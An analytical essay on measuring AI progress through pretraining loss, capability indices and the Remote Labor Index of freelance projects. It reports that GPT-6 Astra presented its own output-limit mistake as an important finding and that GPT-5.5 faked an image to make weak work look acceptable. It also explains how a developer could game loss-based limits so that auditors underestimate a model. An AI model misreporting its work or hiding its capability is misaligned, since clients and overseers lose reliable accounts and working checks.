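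If gw is right, the faster rate is temporary, and the average over the whole period is a better guide than either line. The fall from 0.99 in 2022 to 0.76 in 2026 averages a little under 0.06 a year. At that rate, falling from 0.76 to 0.70 takes about a year, compared with less than five months at METR's faster rate and almost three years at the slower one.

**Help from AI** probably contributed, but it would have to be very large to explain a factor of seven. In *Updates from METR report*, a post about an earlier METR report, Davidson (2026) estimates that additional AI labor has made research about twice as fast so far. Even if all of this speedup went into pretraining, orders of magnitude would accumulate only twice as fast. Davidson also thinks some recent progress sped up simply because it got easier, as it did with reinforcement learning. OpenAI suggests in its own post that pretraining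 could see many fundamental advances in quick succession as soon as 2027, as mathematics recently did, so the company doesn't seem to think this has already happened.

The remaining possibility is that the shape of the graph is a measurement artifact. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that it is. Mowshowitz doubts it but mentions that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out data. The figures also may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. GPT-4o used a different tokenizer from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

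If the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and a model's average loss is 0.91 per token, its total loss is 910. If the new tokenizer splits the same file into 900 tokens, an equally good model still has a total loss of 910, but its loss per token is 1.01. It looks worse than GPT-3.5, although it predicts the file as well as GPT-4. An uncorrected switch to a tokenizer that produces fewer tokens could therefore hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the flat stretch look flatter than it was. The switch couldn't have caused the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

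Ord's other objection is that newer models train on more code, so a test on code exaggerates their general progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against this. Ivanov measured the losses of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, using only text from after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three mixes were strongly correlated. However, losses on individual datasets were not always as strongly correlated, and OpenAI's record uses only one codebase.

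The backlog explanation fits the dates best, and it doesn't exclude the others, since better algorithms would be part of any backlog. OpenAI holds most of the data that could distinguish between them. METR says more data would help to interpret the break, and Cotra asked other companies to publish their losses too, which Anthropic has now done. But losses alone won't show how much of the fall came from compute. To show that, OpenAI would have to publish the training compute of each model, and ideally the losses of models trained with a single recipe at several sizes.

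### Two models with the same loss

For models that have only been pretrained, loss is a good guide to performance. Du (2024) tested language models on 12 datasets and found that pretraining loss predicted how well they did, regardless of the size of the model or its training data. On some tasks, models did no better than random guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, which was the same for each of those tasks. Such a threshold is one way that capability can suddenly start to improve while loss falls smoothly.

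We can know that such thresholds exist without knowing where the next ones are. When OpenAI published its graph, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the graph's vertical axis.

The bigger gap in the pretraining records is that they leave out the further training models get before anyone uses them. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 are the clearest example. Their pretraining losses were roughly the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and o3 scored 149 (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

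Epoch AI's trend for the best models is 16.6 points a year, so a difference of 22 points puts o3 about 16 months of progress ahead of GPT-4o. If a year of progress is worth about one order of magnitude of effective compute, o3 had roughly 20 times as much as GPT-4o when measured by the index, even though it had no more when measured by loss.

Kaplan says that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. At Anthropic, large-scale reinforcement learning gave big gains on the capability index but barely changed the loss. Larsen raised the same problem about written-out reasoning, which is a single prompting trick, but here the scale is much larger.

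Ivanov tried to measure how much progress is not reflected in a model's loss. The data covered 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov used linear regression to predict each model's capability score from its release date and its base model's loss, adjusted for differences between tokenizers. The regression explained 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast.

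About half of the improvement in these models therefore didn't show up in their pretraining loss. Ivanov isn't sure the figure applies to the leading companies' models. It also includes more than better post-training, because the release date is a proxy for anything that improved over time without lowering the loss, such as letting models write longer answers. And 19 models over 18 months is a small sample for separating two trends that run in the same direction.

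### Breaks at different times

The records of loss and capability don't just rise at different rates. They speed up at different times, too. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onward), split the capability index by company and found that the acceleration of 2024 was really an acceleration of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models had a similar one more than a year later. Put next to the loss records, the breaks look like this:

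| Measure | When it sped up | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| Capability index, OpenAI | Mid-to-late 2024 | About 2-fold |
| Capability index, Anthropic | Late 2025 | About 2-fold |
| Pretraining loss, OpenAI | February 2026 | About 7-fold |
| Pretraining loss, Anthropic | 2026 | Less clear |

OpenAI's capabilities began improving faster while its loss was nearly flat. Later, its loss began falling faster, but the trend in the capability indices didn't change. Effective compute growth would therefore appear to speed up in 2024 if calculated from a capability index, and in 2026 if calculated from loss. Because these dates differ for the same company, neither alone is strong evidence of when takeoff began.

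nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's break was simply the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, arriving later than at OpenAI. Others credit coding agents that help with AI research, an explanation that nobody proposed for OpenAI's break in 2024, when agents weren't good enough. The distinction matters for forecasts, because a new training method gives a gain once, while help from AI could keep growing.

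On December 5, 2026, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed a reason for the 2026 mismatch. According to Techkoll's summary of their note, models differ both in how well they predict one token and in how effectively they use many. Loss measures only the first ability. Epoch AI's capability index and a similar one by METR let a model use as many output tokens as are useful, so progress in the second ability can raise its scores even if its loss hardly changes. The balance between the two abilities in OpenAI's models has changed over time.

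An example with invented numbers shows how this could hide a break. Suppose that in 2025 better prediction added 2 points to OpenAI's capability score and better use of tokens added 14. In 2026, prediction adds 10 and use of tokens adds 6. The score rises by 16 points in both years, even though the gain from prediction is five times as large in 2026.

This explanation works only if gains from the second ability slowed just as gains from the first sped up. That would be quite a coincidence if the two were unrelated, but it is less surprising if a company has a limited number of researchers and chips and moved some of them back to pretraining, or if reinforcement learning had used up its easiest gains by then. METR calls its explanation possible, and its researchers review such notes less thoroughly than full reports. A simpler possibility is that the capability indices are noisy and the break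 hasn't had time to show up in them.

### Comparing companies and preventing gaming

OpenAI wants companies to agree on limits based partly on loss, which would require loss to be comparable across companies, and at present it isn't. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This lowers the loss per token, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit than equally good models from OpenAI.

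Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens fixes this part of the problem. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could also make a shared test set fairly easily. They are more worried about gaming. A model that never produces the letter Z gives every token containing it a probability of zero. Because loss is the negative logarithm of probability, a single Z in the test set makes the model's average loss infinite, even if it can do almost anything without that letter.

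An auditor would notice that trick at once, but might miss a subtler one. Suppose a developer takes a model with a loss of 0.76 and makes it assign the correct token a probability of one in a billion at one position in every 200. Each of those tokens then has a loss of about 21, which raises the average to 0.86. With the exponent of 0.05 and no floor, the model's effective compute would appear 12 times smaller, though its ability to write working code might have changed very little.

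Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could read the training code and data, and train a model a little further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. Some cases would still be unclear, because a company might have honest reasons to train its models to predict several tokens at once or to fill in missing words, and such a model could be worse at predicting the next token than one would expect from its other abilities.

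## Paid freelance work as a test of what effective compute leaves out

Pretraining loss and the capability indices both come from tests that researchers built for AI models, but a takeoff forecast is mostly about work that people are now paid to do. The Remote Labor Index directly measures how well AI agents (models that can use tools and act on their own) do some of that work. It is the percentage of real freelance projects that an agent completes at least as well as the professional who did the job.

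### How the index works

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, mostly by paying Upwork freelancers for samples of their past work. Each project has a written brief, any files the freelancer started from, and the finished product. One brief asks for a 3D model of a client's engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Another asks for a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, timed to a recorded voice-over. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The means are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because some projects are very large.

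Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. Small flaws are acceptable if the professional's work also had them, but one critical flaw is enough to fail a project. Evaluators agreed with each other 94% of the time.

The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 work categories, including graphic design, video, audio, architecture, game development and data analysis. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, anything that requires teamwork or talking to the client, and work that takes time to evaluate, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also left out most legal work, for privacy reasons, and content writing, because AI could already do much of it. Leaving out writing makes AI look worse at remote work than it is, but leaving out work with clients and teams probably makes it look better. A score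 of 40% therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 40% of remote work, let alone 40% of the cognitive tasks in Davidson's model.

### The scores

The table combines the original results with later ones from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Period | Agent or model | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus, the best agent | 2.5% |
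| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.7% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Scores of 2.5%, 20.8% and 41.3% correspond to 6, 50 and 99 of the 240 projects. Chance could move the higher scores by five or six percentage points, far too little to explain the difference between Fable 5.2 and the other models.

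On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the same difference looks small. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026, put GPT-6 Astra at 169 and Fable 5.2 at 174. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points is about four months of progress. If a year of progress is worth one order of magnitude of effective compute, five points is worth 2.3 times as much effective compute.

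Even the five points are a little uncertain. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points instead of 169 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The difference may come from a change in Epoch AI's statistical method, which Barry (2026) describes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

### How a small step can double the score

Suppose every project has 20 parts and fails if any part fails. A model that gets each part right 92.5% of the time completes 21% of projects. At 95.7%, it completes 41%. A test that scored the parts separately would show an improvement of only three percentage points.

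The error rate per part still falls from 7.5% to 4.3%, which is not a trivial improvement. The fall is a little over 40% for any fairly large number of parts, provided errors are independent. The doubling of the success rate also sounds more dramatic than the change in failures, which fell by about a quarter, from 79% of projects for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for Fable 5.2.

Epoch AI found a similar gap between meeting individual standards and producing acceptable work when it tested models on its own staff's tasks. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch AI would apply to an employee. Yet Epoch AI would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision. The easier standards may account for much of the 65%. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but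 had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

### Why two models don't make a curve

Two models are too few to show that five ECI points double the amount of freelance work AI can do, because a curve through two points can have almost any shape. A third model, GPT-6 Astra, was two ECI points ahead of Fable 5.1 in Lee's figures and completed 2.9 percentage points more of the freelance projects. At that rate, Fable 5.2, which was five ECI points ahead of Fable 5.1, would have completed 28%, well short of its actual 41.3%. But Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 amounts to only seven projects, so it could easily be chance.

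The size of the step also depends on the test. These scores are all from Anthropic's table:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 20.8% | 21.3% | 41.3% |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 41.4% | 42.5% | 51.4% |
| Software engineering (FrontierSWE) | 65.5% | 62.3% | 69.9% |
| Computer use (OSWorld 2.1) | 79.5% | 87.2% | 89.3% |
| Knowledge work (AA-Briefcase, Elo rating) | 1569 | 1800 | 1785 |

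Fable 5.2 completed almost twice as many freelance projects as Opus 5.5 but had a slightly lower rating on AA-Briefcase. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the freelance result alone shows that Fable 5.2 can do important things earlier models couldn't. That seems right, but the result doesn't show which skill made the difference or whether the next five ECI points will bring a similar gain.

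One overall score can also hide that a model leads in one field and trails in another. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the math version of the ECI but scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Most of the freelance projects are neither math nor software engineering. Finding out how the ECI relates to performance on freelance work would require testing many models from several companies with the same tools and budget.

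### Epoch AI's test of the two leading models

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 at the top of the ECI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of the six met the standard for employees.

This is consistent with the 41.3%, because a freelance brief contains everything the worker needs, while an employee has to gather context and use judgment. In the October tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. A careful researcher would have noticed the mistake and rerun the experiment.

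The task set is also biased toward work that is difficult for AI. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. If researchers keep replacing tasks that AI has mastered, the scores will stay low even as AI takes over more of the work. The scores are still useful for seeing what remains difficult.

### From a trained model to finished work

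Besides training, several things affect how much work AI gets done, including reliability. Reliability has less to do with task length than forecasters who use time horizons assume. The Center for AI Safety grouped the freelance projects by how long the professional had taken on each, and found that the models' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the hours increased. The models couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours. A forecast that converts effective compute into task length may therefore be accurate for software but not for remote work in general.

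A model can also fail at something it has already done. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran each model 63 times across 21 programming tasks. Fable 5.1 solved 20 tasks at least once and succeeded in 58 runs. If each task had three runs, perfect reliability on those 20 would have given 60 successes.

**Tools and effort at run time** can change the result without further training. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the freelance projects when it worked by typing commands and 0.8% when it operated a graphical desktop, though this is weak evidence because the difference is four projects against two. In the 2025 tests, the average attempt cost $2.34, and desktop sessions normally ended after an hour. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety was giving each attempt up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a powerful graphics chip if the project needed one. A second agent acted as a demanding client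 and sent work back for revision, which the Center found improved results. Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is therefore probably due to better conditions.

More capable models don't always take longer. OpenAI estimates that on a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

**Cost per task** determines whether anyone would want to use the model. Suppose a client tries AI first and hires a freelancer if it fails. The attempt saves money on average if

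q × H > c + r

Here q is the AI's chance of success, H is the freelancer's price, c is the cost of running the AI, and r is the cost of checking its work. For the median project, which costs $200, running Fable 5.2 and checking its work must cost less than $83. For GPT-6 Astra, the limit is $42.

O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Fable 5.2 averaged $26.54 and 45 minutes per task in tests by the company Artificial Analysis. If a freelance project cost the same, the client could spend up to $56 on checking. But the Center for AI Safety allowed up to $150 per project for the earlier Fable 5, and an attempt that used the whole amount would lose money on the median project, even with Fable 5.2's success rate. Mazeika and colleagues also calculate how much AI lowers the total cost of all 240 projects, but they count only the AI's successful attempts,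 while a client would have to pay for the failures too.

Two models with the same score can cost very different amounts to run. In Kryukov and Petrov's tests, Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, but Fable 5.1's runs cost $75 in total and Opus 5's cost $120. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026) think Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks. They deliberately left industries such as government and real estate out of their benchmark and chose areas where they expect the best models to matter most.

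**The number of copies** depends on how many chips are available for running AI and how much computation each attempt takes. If a new model succeeds twice as often but needs four times as much computation per attempt, the same chips will complete only half as many projects. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, helper copies that each work on part of a larger job. That is useful for one big project, but we can't infer from it how many separate projects the available chips could support.

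People may also be unable to check the work fast enough. A thousand copies taking 45 minutes per project would produce about 1,300 deliverables an hour. Checking a deliverable took an average of 11.4 minutes in the 2025 evaluations, so checking each one once would require about 250 people working continuously. Mazeika and colleagues expect checking to take longer as AI's mistakes become less obvious.

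AI can't yet do this checking reliably. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was crude. Noticing this required opening and inspecting the 3D file.

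**Adoption** takes time even when the other conditions are met. After Fable 5.1 became good enough at basic charts, Epoch AI partly automated that step in its daily work. Epoch AI is a small organization that studies AI, so most firms will probably be slower. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick points out that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs, so a firm that automates it may still need the same employee for the rest. Davidson's definition of "readily automate" allows organizations a year to adapt, but that is an assumption, and neither the freelance projects nor Epoch AI's tests measure how long firms take.

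### When an input measure is enough

A modeler can reply that effective compute was never meant to include any of this, just as an engine's horsepower doesn't include traffic. That is a good answer for a forecast of what the best AI could do, such as Davidson's, and it is good enough when other parts of a model cover what effective compute leaves out. Davidson, for example, counts the compute for running AI separately, so his model can distinguish one system that takes a lot of compute to run from a million that each take little.

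A forecast that goes straight from effective compute to economic output, or to faster research, leaves out adoption. AI speeds up research only through work that researchers hand over to it and can afford to run. Adoption delays are probably shortest inside AI companies, where users know the models well and can check much of the code automatically, so leaving adoption out is a smaller problem for a forecast of AI research than for one of GDP.

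Run-time effort needs different treatment because effective compute often already includes some of it. If a company calculates effective compute from a capability index, letting its model work longer on each question can raise the score, and so raise effective compute, without further training. A modeler who then adds a separate bonus for run-time effort counts the same gain twice. To prevent this, the modeler could compare models at the same cost per task, or include the run-time budget in the definition of effective compute along with the test and the reference recipe.
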